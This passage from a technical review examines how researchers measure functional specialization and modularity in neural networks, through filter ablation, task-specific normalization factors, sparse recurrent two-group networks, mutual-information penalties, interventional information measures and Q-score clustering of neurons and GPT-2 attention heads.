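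They then trained a single network on both tasks, without building in any division between them. In each layer, they ranked the filters by how much removing each one raised the network's loss on faces, then ranked them again for objects. They silenced the top filters in one ranking, measured the loss on both tasks, and repeated this with the other ranking. The network had developed separate systems for faces and objects, and the division was clearer in later layers.

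The ranking does not guarantee this result. A filter ranks high for faces if silencing it lowers performance on faces, regardless of the effect on objects. If the tasks shared their most important filters, the same filters would top both rankings, and silencing either group would harm both tasks.

Dobs and colleagues also tested visual categories other than faces. The networks developed separate filters for these too, though the amount of separation depended on the pair of tasks.

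### Redundancy

Silencing groups of filters also helps when several units are redundant. Suppose two neurons each have an activity of 1 when a face is present, and an output neuron has a weight of 10 on each and a bias of −5. The log-odds for "face" are then 15. Silencing either neuron alone lowers them to 5, which is still a probability of 0.993. Accuracy does not change, so each neuron looks unused. Silencing both lowers the log-odds to −5 and the probability to 0.007.

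In this example, a score based on log-odds would detect each neuron, since removing either one lowers the log-odds by 10. The score works less well when hundreds of units contribute. If 1,000 neurons contribute equally to log-odds of 20, each accounts for only 0.02.

Most units in AlexNet's fully connected layers had very low scores for both tasks. Scholte and colleagues attribute this to the large number of units and to dropout, a training method that silences random units at every step. Dropout discourages units from depending on one another, so removing any one of them has little effect. The low scores make it hard to tell how much the tasks share in these layers, but they don't mean that the layers are unimportant.

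Ablating units in groups controls for redundancy, but the result may then depend on how the experimenter chose the group. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) checks this for units that respond mainly to faces. When these units were silenced, recognition suffered more for categories that activated them more strongly, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was also −0.61 under another rule for choosing the units, −0.54 for the most selective 1 percent in each layer, and −0.60 for the face units of a single layer.

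The same work tested whether face units in earlier layers feed those in later ones. Silencing them in the first five layers strongly reduced the sixth layer's response to faces relative to its response to other categories. Ablating units in an early layer can therefore impair a specific task by depriving later units of their input, so the impairment doesn't show that the task's own computation takes place in that early layer.

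### General damage

The opposite error occurs when a unit looks shared because removing it disrupts the rest of the network. Suppose a neuron's activity is between 4.9 and 5.1 for every image, and a later neuron that serves both tasks has a bias of −5 to compensate. The first neuron carries almost no information about either task, but setting it to zero lowers the later neuron's input by about 5, which can shut that neuron off for every image and harm both tasks. Setting the first neuron to its average of 5 instead changes almost nothing.

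The noisy values that Scholte and colleagues use address this problem by removing the information in a unit's activity without forcing that activity to zero. Another option is to replace the activity with its average. Both methods can still cause general damage when the experimenter replaces many units at once, because the resulting combination may never occur in normal operation.

Silencing a random group of filters of the same size therefore gives a useful comparison. If silencing random filters harms objects as much as silencing the top face filters does, the loss on objects isn't evidence of sharing. A double dissociation, in which silencing the face filters harms only faces and silencing the object filters harms only objects, is stronger evidence of separation. The first result alone might simply mean that faces are the more fragile task, but that can't explain the second. General damage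 can also hide a real division, as Saha and colleagues found when they silenced weakly specialized neurons in a recurrent network.

Testing more categories makes general damage easier to recognise. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes such a test on Topo-Omni, a model that handles several kinds of input. Suppressing the 10 percent of units in its vision component that were most selective for faces reduced face identification almost to zero. Accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unaffected, so the suppression had not disabled vision in general. When the experimenters instead pushed 15 percent of the face-selective units towards their "face" response, the model reported a face for nearly every picture.

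### Sharing by depth in recent networks

Newer studies include tasks that require an answer for every pixel, and they can measure sharing without removing any part of the network. Şuteu and Şerban (2025), in *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization*, trained a network to label the objects in indoor scenes, estimate depth and find the direction each surface faces. All three tasks use the same filters, but for each filter, every task has its own learned factor between 0 and 1 that scales the filter's output. They call a filter specialized if one task's factor is more than half the sum of all the tasks' factors.

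The percentage of specialized filters rose with depth in several training runs. Averaging along paths does not explain this rise, because the factors are separate parameters. They all start at 0.5, so no layer has any specialized filters at the start of training. Şuteu and Şerban also removed the 200 most important filters for each task in turn, and performance fell much more on that task than on the others.

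The definition of "specialized" here is lenient. A filter with factors of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 qualifies because 0.9 is 53 percent of the total, but its purity is only 0.09. The number of specialized filters also depends on how quickly training changes the factors compared with the other weights. The table gives the network's average performance relative to three separate networks.

| Learning rate of the factors, relative to other weights | Use of filters | Performance |
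|---|---|---|
| 1 | nearly the same for all tasks | +4.0% |
| 10 | somewhat different | +5.7% |
| 100 | widely different | +6.9% |
| 1,000 | factors close to 0 or 1 | +4.3% |

Changing the learning rate can thus move the same network from almost complete sharing to almost complete division, and the network performs best somewhere in between. The depth trend comes from networks trained at a learning rate of 100. Şuteu and Şerban caution that pretrained networks might behave differently if the factors are added later.

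They also report that the tasks share most of their capacity. They calculate this by treating each task's factors as a vector and finding how much of it lies in the space spanned by the other tasks' vectors. But because all the factors are positive, even unrelated vectors point in broadly similar directions. With three tasks and factors drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the shared part would have about 80 percent of the vector's length. The finding needs to be compared with that figure before it can count as evidence of sharing.

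Reading the factors directly gave more consistent results across training runs than ablation did. For 40 tasks on photographs of faces, such as detecting a smile or a hat, Şuteu and Şerban used the factors to compare which tasks used similar filters in each of seven training runs. The similarities had an average rank correlation of 0.80 between runs. When they ablated single filters in an ordinary network with no task-specific factors, the correlation was 0.27, and only the strongest pairs, such as smiling and high cheekbones, were reliable. The difference may partly reflect the networks rather than the measures, but it is a reason for caution about single-unit scores from one training run.

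Other recent studies find a similar pattern with different methods. *ViT-Split* (2025) reports that in large pretrained vision models, features in the early layers are similar across tasks, while those in later layers diverge. *Multi-Task Semantic Communication With Graph Attention-Based Feature Correlation Extraction* (2025) examines how strongly each task draws on each block of layers. All tasks in a set of five relied more on the early layers than tasks in smaller sets did. Related tasks, such as estimating depth and surface direction, drew on the same blocks.

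Şuteu and Şerban also varied relatedness gradually, which was not possible in the comparison of two AlexNets. They replaced the surface task with a second depth task and added increasing amounts of random noise to its correct answers. As the noise increased, the two depth tasks used less similar filters, and each had more capacity of its own. However, random noise that averages to zero does not change the best prediction, which is still the true depth. The tasks may have separated because weight updates from the noisy task interfered with those from the clean one, even though both tasks needed the same features.

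## Recurrent networks of two groups: separate wiring against separate function

If no connection joins two parts of a network, as in the fully split what-and-where networks, neither part can contribute to the other's task. Most networks have some connections between their parts, so their wiring alone doesn't show whether the parts do different things. Béna and Goodman used small networks whose wiring they could control exactly to study how few connections there must be between two parts for them to do different things.

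### Two groups and two digits

Their networks are recurrent, meaning that the neurons' activity at one time step feeds back into the network at the next. Each network has two groups of n neurons, with n = 25 in the main experiment. Every neuron connects to every other neuron in its group, but only a fraction p of the n² possible connections exists in each direction between the groups.

Each group sees a picture of one handwritten digit. If both digits are even or both are odd, the correct answer is the first digit. Otherwise, it is the second. For 0 and 3, the answer is 3. A group that recognises its own digit needs only one bit from the other group, whether the other digit is odd or even, rather than the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit fully. The task therefore allows an almost complete division of labour, but a network can also solve it by having both groups recognise both digits.

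The Q score of such a network follows from p. There are 2n² connections inside the groups and 2pn² between them, so a fraction 1/(1 + p) lies inside. Chance would put half of them there, which gives

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

Q is 0 when the groups are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when no connection joins them.

### Measuring what each group does

Béna and Goodman use three measures of specialization. Each produces a number M(g, k) for how strongly group g is linked to digit k.

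- **Probing:** They freeze the trained network and train a new readout to recognise digit k from group g alone. M is its accuracy.
- **Ablation:** They train one readout to recognise the digits from both groups, then mask one group's activity and measure how much accuracy is lost on each digit.
- **Correlation:** They compare the group's activity on pairs of examples that share digit k. M is the average correlation.

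They then rescale M so that its baseline value b becomes 0, and compare the two digits and the two groups:

$$\bar M(g,k) = \frac{M(g,k) - b}{1-b}, \qquad F_g = \bar M(g,1) - \bar M(g,2), \qquad \text{specialization} = \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{2}$$

For probing, b is 0.1, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. If the readout from group 1 recognises the first digit 91 percent of the time and the second 37 percent, the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.3, and F₁ is 0.6. If group 2 has the same accuracies with the digits swapped, the network scores 0.6. The network scores 0 if both groups recognise both digits equally well, or if one group recognises both and the other recognises neither.

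*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, the first version of the work, describes a pitfall of probing. A readout trained on all of a group's neurons can recognise the digit very well even if the recurrent weights are random and untrained. The group's activity still contains much of the original picture, so the readout can do the recognising itself.

The remedy is a bottleneck of five neurons between each group and its readout. Five neurons can carry the identity of a digit but little of the picture. The measurement has three steps:

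1. Train the whole network, including the bottleneck, on the main task.
2. Freeze everything except the weights and biases from one group's bottleneck to its readout.
3. Reset those and retrain them to recognise one of the digits.

High accuracy now means that the group had already extracted the digit's identity, but not that the network uses it for its answer. The ablation measure doesn't fully settle whether the network uses it, because it records how much ablation harms a readout trained afterwards, not the network's own answer on the main task.

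### How sparse the connections must be

With 25 neurons per group, all three measures showed only weak specialization even when Q was above 0.4. They rose sharply as Q approached its maximum of 0.5.

The first version of the work used groups of 100 neurons and a score based on weight masks instead of ablation. The probing and correlation scores began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49. The mask score rose earlier, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4. A network with a Q of 0.35 could have little or no specialization on any of the three scores.

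This is partly because Q measures a proportion, while the groups' ability to share information depends on how many connections they have. The table shows both for groups of 100 neurons.

| Fraction p of possible connections | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.4999 |

A Q of 0.4 is 80 percent of the maximum but still leaves 1,100 connections in each direction for a task that needs only one bit. Nearly all of the change in function occurs in the last tenth of the scale. Q also depends on network size. With 100 connections in each direction, it is 0.49 for groups of 100 neurons and 0.36 for groups of 25. Béna and Goodman note that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity and that they did not systematically test alternatives.

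*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise warns that building separate modules into a network doesn't guarantee that they acquire meaningful functions. Its method makes modules compete for inputs during training. On a set of photographs, sending each input to a single module produced strong specialization and kept accuracy within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

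### Correlated inputs and limited resources

Béna and Goodman also varied how often the two digits were the same. When the digits were strongly correlated, the groups did not specialize, because knowing one digit reveals much about the other. Specialization was stronger when the two groups received letters from separate sets, so that learning to recognize one group's letters helped less with the other's.

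The effect of correlation is hard to interpret, because correlation can lower the score even when it doesn't reduce specialization. Suppose the digits are equal half the time, and group 1 contains information about the first digit only. A readout that reports the first digit will also give the correct second digit half the time. After rescaling, this accuracy becomes 0.44, so two perfectly separate groups would score only 0.56. Testing the trained network on independent pairs of digits, with a readout also trained on independent pairs, would remove this effect.

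The groups specialized more when resources were scarce, but which resource mattered most depended on the inputs. When each group received only its own digit, the number of connections between the groups mattered most, because a group could get information about the other digit only through them. When both groups received both digits, the number of neurons mattered most. The groups specialized once they were too small for either to recognise both digits alone, though still less than with separate inputs.

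Specialization was higher when the groups shared a readout than when each had its own and the group with the larger maximum output determined the answer. Networks with separate readouts often developed one group that determined most of the answers and therefore had to carry information about both digits. If that group carries equal information about both, the network's specialization score can't exceed 0.5, even if the other group carries information only about its own digit. Béna and Goodman point out that determining the answer and supplying context are arguably specialized roles, which their measures do not detect.

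### Specialization changes while the network runs

A recurrent network has a separate state at every time step, so its specialization can change while it works on a single example. Béna and Goodman measured this in networks with separate inputs and a shared readout. When the pictures stayed the same and the groups had many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate, then stayed level. They suggest that further communication had little value because all the information was available from the start.

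Adding fresh noise to the pictures at every step made continued communication between the groups useful, and specialization in densely connected networks kept falling. In another test, each digit appeared out of pure noise at a random time. Both groups initially specialized in whichever digit appeared first. After the second appeared, each group specialized in its own digit before specialization declined again. A score for such a network is therefore incomplete without the time step at which it was measured.

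### Separate scores for inputs, outputs and activity

Béna and Goodman fixed the wiring and observed the function, whereas *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* makes the activity of two groups more distinct during training and observes the effect on the weights.

The push comes from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 if the two are independent. A second neural network estimates the mutual information between the groups by learning how real pairs of group activities differ from shuffled pairs. The main network trains to reduce

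$$\text{task error} + \lambda_{\text{reg}} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum w^2 + \lambda_I\, \hat I(\text{group 1};\, \text{group 2})$$

where the second term penalises large weights and the third is the estimated mutual information. The λs set the strength of each penalty.

Tomoda and colleagues used 40 neurons for storing two bits. Each bit has an "on" and an "off" input, and the network must hold each bit's value until the next pulse changes it. They used 100 neurons for separating two added signals from the chaotic Lorenz and Rössler systems.

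Three separability scores compare the groups. All have the same form:

$$D = \frac{\left|\sum_i s_i\,(a_{i1} - a_{i2})\right|}{\sum_i (a_{i1} + a_{i2})}$$

Here s_i is +1 for neurons in group 1 and −1 for those in group 2, and a_ij is the strength of the link between neuron i and task j. For D_in, a_ij is the total absolute weight from task j's inputs to the neuron; for D_out, the total absolute weight from the neuron to task j's outputs; and for D_cor, the average absolute correlation between the neuron's activity and those outputs. A score is 1 if each group is linked only to its own task, and 0 if the groups have no opposing preferences overall.

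These scores depend on the groups chosen in advance. If each group had ten neurons that served only the first bit and ten that served only the second, every neuron would be exclusive, but all three scores could be 0. So a low D doesn't prove that neurons are shared. But in the memory networks trained without the mutual-information penalty, the individual correlations showed that most neurons responded to both bits.

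The table gives average scores over 20 runs. The last two columns are Q scores for the same two groups, one calculated from the weights between neurons and the other from the correlations between their activities.

| Task and training | D_in | D_out | D_cor | Q, weights | Q, activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, both penalties | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Memory, no information penalty | – | – | 0.07 | – | −0.02 |
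| Signals, both penalties | – | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Signals, information penalty only | – | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| Signals, no information penalty | – | 0.02 | – | −0.005 | – |

In the fourth row, the groups' activities are clearly separated but their weights hardly are, so a measure based on weights alone would have missed the division almost entirely. This is the reverse of the two-digit result, where clearly separated wiring went with little separation in function.

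Adding the weight penalty brought the separation of the wiring closer to the separation of function. This is probably because, once a group carries little information about a signal, its weights to that signal's output contribute little, and the penalty can shrink them with almost no loss of performance. The same kind of penalty did not separate the wiring in the feedforward networks that Qian and colleagues trained, but nothing in those networks had separated the activity first.

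The division did not improve performance on the memory task. Networks trained with the information penalty had an error of 0.146, and those trained without it had an error of 0.166, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Runs in which one group fell silent

In 10 of the 20 memory runs, the Q score for the weights stayed below 0.1. In a representative case, group 2 handled both bits and group 1 had lost most of its connections. Group 1's activity was largely noise, so the groups shared little information and satisfied the penalty without dividing the work. Low mutual information between two groups is therefore not enough to show that each has a task.

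At least some of the ten runs with weakly separated wiring must have separated in function. D_cor cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.623 over all 20 runs means that these ten averaged at least about 0.25. If all ten had ended with one silent group and another that served both bits equally, their average would have been close to 0.

### Function separated before wiring

Tomoda and colleagues tracked the scores during training. On the memory task, the Q score for activity rose rapidly within the first 300 of 1,000 training steps, while the Q score for weights rose more gradually. D_cor also rose before D_in and D_out. The signal task showed the same order, with more variation between runs. They conclude that function separates first and probably drives the reorganisation of the wiring.

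The training method may cause this order. The information penalty acts directly on the groups' activity, and the weights change only to reduce that penalty. For the memory task, the time course also comes from only the ten runs in which the wiring eventually separated. The result is good evidence about networks trained with this penalty, but networks that separate for other reasons may follow a different order.

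### Damage to one group

A correlation between a neuron's activity and an output doesn't prove that the output depends on that neuron. Tomoda and Yamaguti (2026), in *Mutual information minimization enhances noise robustness and induces fault containment*, used ablation to test for this dependence in the signal task. For each output, they identified the group whose activity correlated with it more strongly. They then randomly chose up to 20 of the 50 neurons in that group or in the other one, silenced them, and measured R², the share of the signal's variation that the output reproduced.

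Silencing 20 neurons in the Lorenz output's own group lowered its R² by 0.878 more than silencing 20 in the other group. In networks trained without the information penalty, the difference was only 0.043. For the Rössler output, the differences were 0.211 with the penalty and 0.014 without it. The correlations were thus a correct guide to which group each output depended on, although the division was much sharper for Lorenz than for Rössler.

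These figures cover only the networks Tomoda and Yamaguti analysed, which had an average R² above 0.997. Of the networks trained with the information penalty, 21 of 107 reached that threshold, compared with 36 of 50 trained with the weight penalty alone. Among the networks analysed, those trained with the information penalty tolerated more input noise. Their R² fell below 0.9 when the noise reached 18 percent of the input range, compared with 14 percent for those trained with the weight penalty alone.

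### What weights and activity can each get wrong

A research team that began at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, mentored by John Wentworth, argued that neither weights nor ordinary activity statistics are a sound basis for measuring separation. The team wrote *Selection Theorems*, a sequence of forum posts on how to measure modularity and what causes it.

Their first argument against using weights is that a neuron can have large incoming weights but never be active, which also distorts the weight version of purity. For example, a ReLU neuron always outputs 0 if it has a bias of −20 and a weight of 5 from each of two inputs between 0 and 1. Scores such as Q still count both weights in full because they ignore the bias.

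Connections that have no effect can still change the score of a whole network. Suppose the weights inside two equal groups add up to 90 and those between them to 10, and every connection between the groups leads to a neuron that is never active. Q is 0.4, even though neither group affects the other. Counting only the working connections would give the maximum of 0.5.

Even a working connection may carry much less information than its weight suggests. If the receiving neuron reacts only to whether a signal is positive, it gets at most one bit, and only 0.47 bits when the signal is positive for nine inputs in ten.

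Measuring the mutual information between two parts avoids these errors but introduces another. In the team's example, a network counts the ducks and the shadows in a picture. Ducks cast many of the shadows, so the two counts are correlated. Even if the network computes them in completely separate parts, the activity in one part will reveal a lot about the activity in the other.

As a simplified example, suppose one part of a network detects ducks and another detects shadows. Ducks and shadows each appear in half the pictures, and the two detectors agree 90 percent of the time. The detectors then have 0.53 bits of mutual information, even though there are no connections between them.

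Tomoda and colleagues' information penalty would have the same problem if the tasks were correlated. If each group fully determines its own output, the groups must share at least as much information as the outputs do. Pushing their mutual information below that level would damage a correct division of labour. The two stored bits are independent, and the two chaotic signals share little information, so these experiments largely avoid the problem.

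Subtracting the information that both parts share with the input does not help, because it can hide one part's dependence on the other. In an ordinary network without noise, the input determines the activity of every neuron, so nothing would remain after the subtraction. This would be true even if part B divided the input by three and part C added B's result to the input, so that C depended on B.

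### Intervening on one part and measuring the other

The team's proposed remedy is to change B's activity and see whether C responds. The experimenter first runs the network on its training data and records how often B takes each value. In a second run, B's value is drawn at random with those frequencies, regardless of the input. The information that passes from B to C is then

$$I(B \to C) = \sum_{b,\,c} P(b)\, P(c \mid do(B=b))\, \log_2 \frac{P(c \mid do(B=b))}{P(c)}$$

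The expression do(B = b) means that the experimenter sets B to the value b rather than just observing that value. The result is a mutual information only if P(c) is C's distribution in the second run.

This gives the correct results for the earlier examples. Changing the duck detector's activity does not affect the shadow detector, so the measure is 0 bits. It is also 0 bits for a neuron that is never active. In the division example, C's value changes with B's, so the measure is positive.

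*When the map is better than the territory* (2016) traces the idea of measuring information between interventions and their effects to the "effective information" that Giulio Tononi and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s and the "information flow" of Ay and Polani (2008). *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) applied effective information to neural networks. It randomised one layer and measured that layer's mutual information with the next.

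Effective information makes every possible value of the source equally likely, while the forum proposal uses the values that occur in the training data. If a neuron has large outgoing weights but is never active on the training data, setting it to random values will affect later neurons and make it look influential. Drawing from its observed values keeps it at 0, so the measure is 0 bits.

Averaging over inputs can also hide an influence. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and C is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If A is 1 half the time, C is 1 half the time whichever value the experimenter gives B. The formula therefore gives 0 bits, although changing B changes C for any given input. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) defines effective information for both single variables and sets of variables. By that definition, B alone sends 0 bits to C, but A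 and B together send 1 bit. The forum measure could detect B's influence if the experimenter varied B separately for each input.

When the team published the proposal in 2022, they had checked it only on a simple thought experiment with coin tosses and had no proof that it was the right measure. They were least sure which values to give B, and had not worked out how to treat parts that span several layers and influence each other in both directions. They also doubted that single neurons were the right units, and considered using directions in the space of activities instead.

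To turn the measure into a degree of separation, the team suggested calculating the information exchanged across every possible division of the network into two parts, then dividing the average by the minimum. A network of only 50 neurons has about 560 trillion such divisions, so they proposed estimating the average from a sample and using a search algorithm to look for the minimum.

Measuring even a single division is difficult. The team suggested sorting each neuron's activity into about ten ranges, but a group of 25 neurons then has about 10²⁵ possible combined states, too many to estimate their frequencies by counting. In networks like those of Béna and Goodman, the experimenter at least knows which division to test.

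## Grouping neurons when no tasks are labelled

Béna and Goodman knew in advance which two groups of neurons to compare, but experimenters often don't. For example, a network that classifies handwritten digits has ten outputs, but nobody has said whether it splits the job into subtasks or what those might be. An experimenter can still look for groups of neurons that have many links to one another or behave alike, and then investigate what each group does.

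### The Q score

Most of this work uses the Q score, which compares the links inside groups with the number expected by chance. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) gives the standard formula, which is equivalent to a sum over the groups g of a network with m links:

$$Q = \sum_{g}\left[\frac{L_g}{m} - \left(\frac{K_g}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

L_g is the number of links inside group g. K_g is the number of link ends at its neurons, so a link inside the group counts twice and a link that leaves it counts once. The first term is the share of all links that lie inside the group. The second is roughly the share that would lie there if we rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of links the same. If links have weights, we sum the weights instead of counting links.

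For example, four neurons might form a chain, with links a–b, b–c and c–d. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, two of the three links lie inside a group. Each group has half of all the link ends, so if the links were random, we would expect a quarter of them inside each group, or half in total. Q is therefore 2/3 − 1/2, or about 0.17, which is higher than for any other grouping.

| Grouping | Links inside groups | Expected by chance | Q |
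|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| {a, d}, {b, c} | 0.33 | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| all four together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| each neuron alone | 0 | 0.28 | −0.28 |

When nobody supplies the groups, a program searches for the grouping with the highest Q. Four neurons can be grouped in 15 ways and ten in 115,975, so the search has to be approximate for real networks.

Unlike a count of exclusive neurons, Q does not depend on inputs or outputs. If both groups in the example feed the outputs of both tasks, all four neurons are shared and the degree of separation is 0, but Q is still 0.17.

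Q also has a different scale. A network of g equal groups with no links between them has a Q of 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. Putting every neuron in one group always gives 0, so the best grouping can't score below 0. Even in a random network, some grouping will usually match chance patterns in the wiring and score above 0. A Q found by searching for the best grouping therefore needs a baseline, such as an untrained network or one with shuffled weights.

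### Clusters in the weights

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) looked for groups of neurons in small image classifiers, based on the networks' weights. It used the normalized cut, a measure related to Q. Each group's value is the weight of the connections that leave the group divided by the total weight attached to its neurons. The network's score is the sum of these values, and a low score means the groups are clearly separated.

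The experimenters trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, then gradually removed 90 percent of the weights while training continued. A clustering algorithm then divided each network into four groups. The experimenters also shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered every shuffled copy. The table shows how many networks, out of ten, had clearer groups than all 320 of their shuffled copies. Dropout is the training method that turns off random neurons at every step.

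| Images | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 7 | 10 |
| Clothing | 10 | 10 |
| Photographs in ten classes | 1 | 9 |

The groups were clearer than chance but far from separate. Average scores ranged from about 1.7 to 2.1. With four groups, a score of 2 means that, on average, half of the weight attached to a group leads outside it. The 2020 paper calls the networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

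In one of its control experiments, networks memorized random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. After pruning, all of them had clearer groups than their shuffled copies, with an average score of 1.88, the same as for networks trained on clothing images without dropout. Random labels contain no subtasks to separate, so clear groups in the weights are not evidence that a network has found subtasks.

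In *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) extended this line of work to much larger image classifiers. They reported that these networks are often highly clusterable and that their parts are often specialized.

### Similar responses or similar effects

Lange and colleagues grouped neurons by what they do instead of how they are wired. They scored the similarity of every pair of neurons in a layer, treated the similarities as link weights and searched for the grouping with the highest Q. Their four basic measures of similarity are

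$$
\begin{aligned}
S^{\text{cov}}_{ij} &= \left|\operatorname{cov}(h_i, h_j)\right| &\qquad
S^{\text{in}}_{ij} &= \left|\operatorname{mean}\sum_p \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_p}\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_p}\right| \\
S^{\text{out}}_{ij} &= \left|\operatorname{mean}\sum_o \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j}\right| &\qquad
S^{\text{loss}}_{ij} &= \left|\operatorname{mean}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|
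\end{aligned}
$$

Here h is a neuron's activity, x_p a pixel, y_o an output and L the error, and the means are over images.

The two measures in the top row are "upstream", because they depend on how neurons respond to inputs. The covariance is high if two neurons' activities rise and fall together across images, and S^in is high if changing the same pixels affects both neurons. The measures in the bottom row are "downstream". S^out is high if both neurons affect the same outputs, and S^loss is high if changing one neuron alters how strongly the other affects the error.

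For example, suppose one neuron has weights of 2 and 0 to two outputs. If a second neuron's weights are 0 and 3, their S^out is 0, and if its weights are 3 and 0, their S^out is 6. Each measure also has a normalized version, which divides by √(S_ii S_jj) so that a few very active or influential neurons don't dominate the score. Normalizing changes the 6 to 1.

Lange and colleagues trained more than 300 fully connected networks to recognize handwritten digits. The main experiment used two hidden layers of 64 neurons and varied the strength of dropout, L2 regularization (a penalty on the squared weights) and L1 regularization (a penalty on their absolute values). As a baseline, they scored 100 untrained networks of each shape.

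Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did, especially on the upstream measures, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of groups hardly changed, but the groups became more distinct. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the neurons within a group behave almost identically, perhaps so that others can supply the same information when one is silenced.

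A high Q can therefore reflect redundancy instead of a division of labour. If a layer of 64 neurons consists of four unrelated sets of 16 identical neurons, its Q is 0.75, even if recognizing each digit requires all four sets.

The weight penalties had smaller effects. Lange and colleagues had expected L2 to make little difference and L1 to raise Q by removing connections between groups. Both raised it modestly, perhaps because they left the networks with similar numbers of near-zero weights. In wider networks, dropout had a much weaker effect, and a stronger L1 penalty began to raise Q on the downstream measures. This L1 effect was fragile, since increasing the penalty further soon prevented the network from learning.

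### Why the two sides disagree

Lange and colleagues then compared the groups that different measures found in the same layer of the same network. Upstream measures mostly agreed with one another, as did downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. The same pattern appeared in the wider and deeper networks.

Two measures could produce different groups just because a layer has many groupings with nearly the same Q. To check this, Lange and colleagues took the groups found with one measure and calculated their Q using the similarities from another. The groups transferred poorly between upstream and downstream measures, which confirmed that the two kinds of measure group neurons differently.

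Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas the agreement among upstream measures emerged during training. Training also brought the two groups of measures slightly closer together.

The five-neuron toy network shows how such a disagreement can arise. Grouping neurons that read the same inputs puts h1 with h3 and h4 with h5, and leaves h2 alone. Grouping neurons that feed the same outputs puts h1 with h5 and h2 with h4, and leaves h3 alone. No pair is together in both groupings, although the first correctly describes the input wiring and the second the output wiring.

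An input-side count therefore can't replace an output-side count, even in the same network. It is still unknown how much the two counts disagree in networks with several distinct tasks. Digit recognition may have no natural division, and Lange and colleagues think the two sides might align better in larger models and on more structured tasks.

### Comparing groups with known roles

One way to test whether unlabelled groups mean anything is to apply the method to a network where other experiments have already identified the roles of some parts. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, did this with the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Earlier work had found 26 heads that the model uses to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, and had sorted those heads into seven roles.

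Li and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text and recorded the size of each head's output at every token. They correlated these sizes between heads and searched for groups with a high Q. In one version, they first removed the part of each head's activity that varied with the overall size of the signal all heads read from.

| | Trained model | Roles shuffled among the 26 heads | Random weights |
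|---|---|---|---|
| Share of heads in the main group for their role | 0.81–0.85 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Normalized mutual information | 0.37–0.41 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The share of heads in the top row is less impressive when compared with the baselines, and it would be 1 if a single group contained every head. The normalized mutual information is more informative because it also depends on whether different roles fall into different groups. On its scale of 0 to 1, the groups recovered the roles only partially, though clearly better than chance.

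The way Li and colleagues chose the groups may have raised these baselines. They multiplied the chance term in Q by a factor γ, tried 16 values of γ from 0.5 to 2, and kept the grouping with the highest resulting score. A smaller γ subtracts less from every grouping's score, so this rule strongly favours 0.5, the setting that tends to produce the fewest and largest groups.

The roles came from experiments that changed the heads' activity. Because the groups came from correlations alone, Li and colleagues propose using them to find candidates for causal tests.

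### Boolean tasks and the path test

*Neural Sculpting* (Patil, Michael and Dovrolis, 2023) uses tasks built with a known division. In one task, the network has four binary inputs and four outputs. Outputs y₁ and y₂ depend only on inputs x₁ and x₂, and outputs y₃ and y₄ depend only on x₃ and x₄. The method has to recover this division from the trained network without being given it.

Every input in a fully connected network has the same number of paths to every output, so Patil and colleagues compared the strengths of the paths. They multiplied the absolute weights along each path from input i to output j and added up the products:

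$$\pi(i,j) = \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{w \,\in\, \text{path}} |w|$$

If the wiring reflects the task, π should be much smaller for pairs in different halves, such as x₁ and y₃, than for pairs in the same half. A statistical test checks whether the difference is larger than expected by chance.

Patil and colleagues trained nine networks, with one to three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 neurons. All of them learned the task perfectly. The three with one hidden layer passed the test, and the six deeper ones failed.

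Cancellation is one likely reason. In the example where h_a = x₁ + x₂ and h_b = x₁ − x₂, the path strength from x₁ to y₂ is ½ + ½ = 1, the same as from x₁ to y₁, even though y₂ doesn't depend on x₁. Qian and colleagues point out that a network has many more ways to mix its inputs and later unmix them than to keep them apart. The path test ignores signs, as weight-based purity does, but it avoids one of purity's weaknesses. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves π unchanged because the larger incoming weights and smaller outgoing weights offset each other in every product.

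Depth also weakens the contrast, even without cancellation. Suppose each layer has two equal halves, and 80 percent of the weight leaving every neuron stays in its own half. With L layers of weights, the share of total path strength that starts and ends in the same half is (1 + 0.6^L)/2, which is 68 percent with one hidden layer, 61 percent with two and 56 percent with three.

### Pruning neurons, then connections

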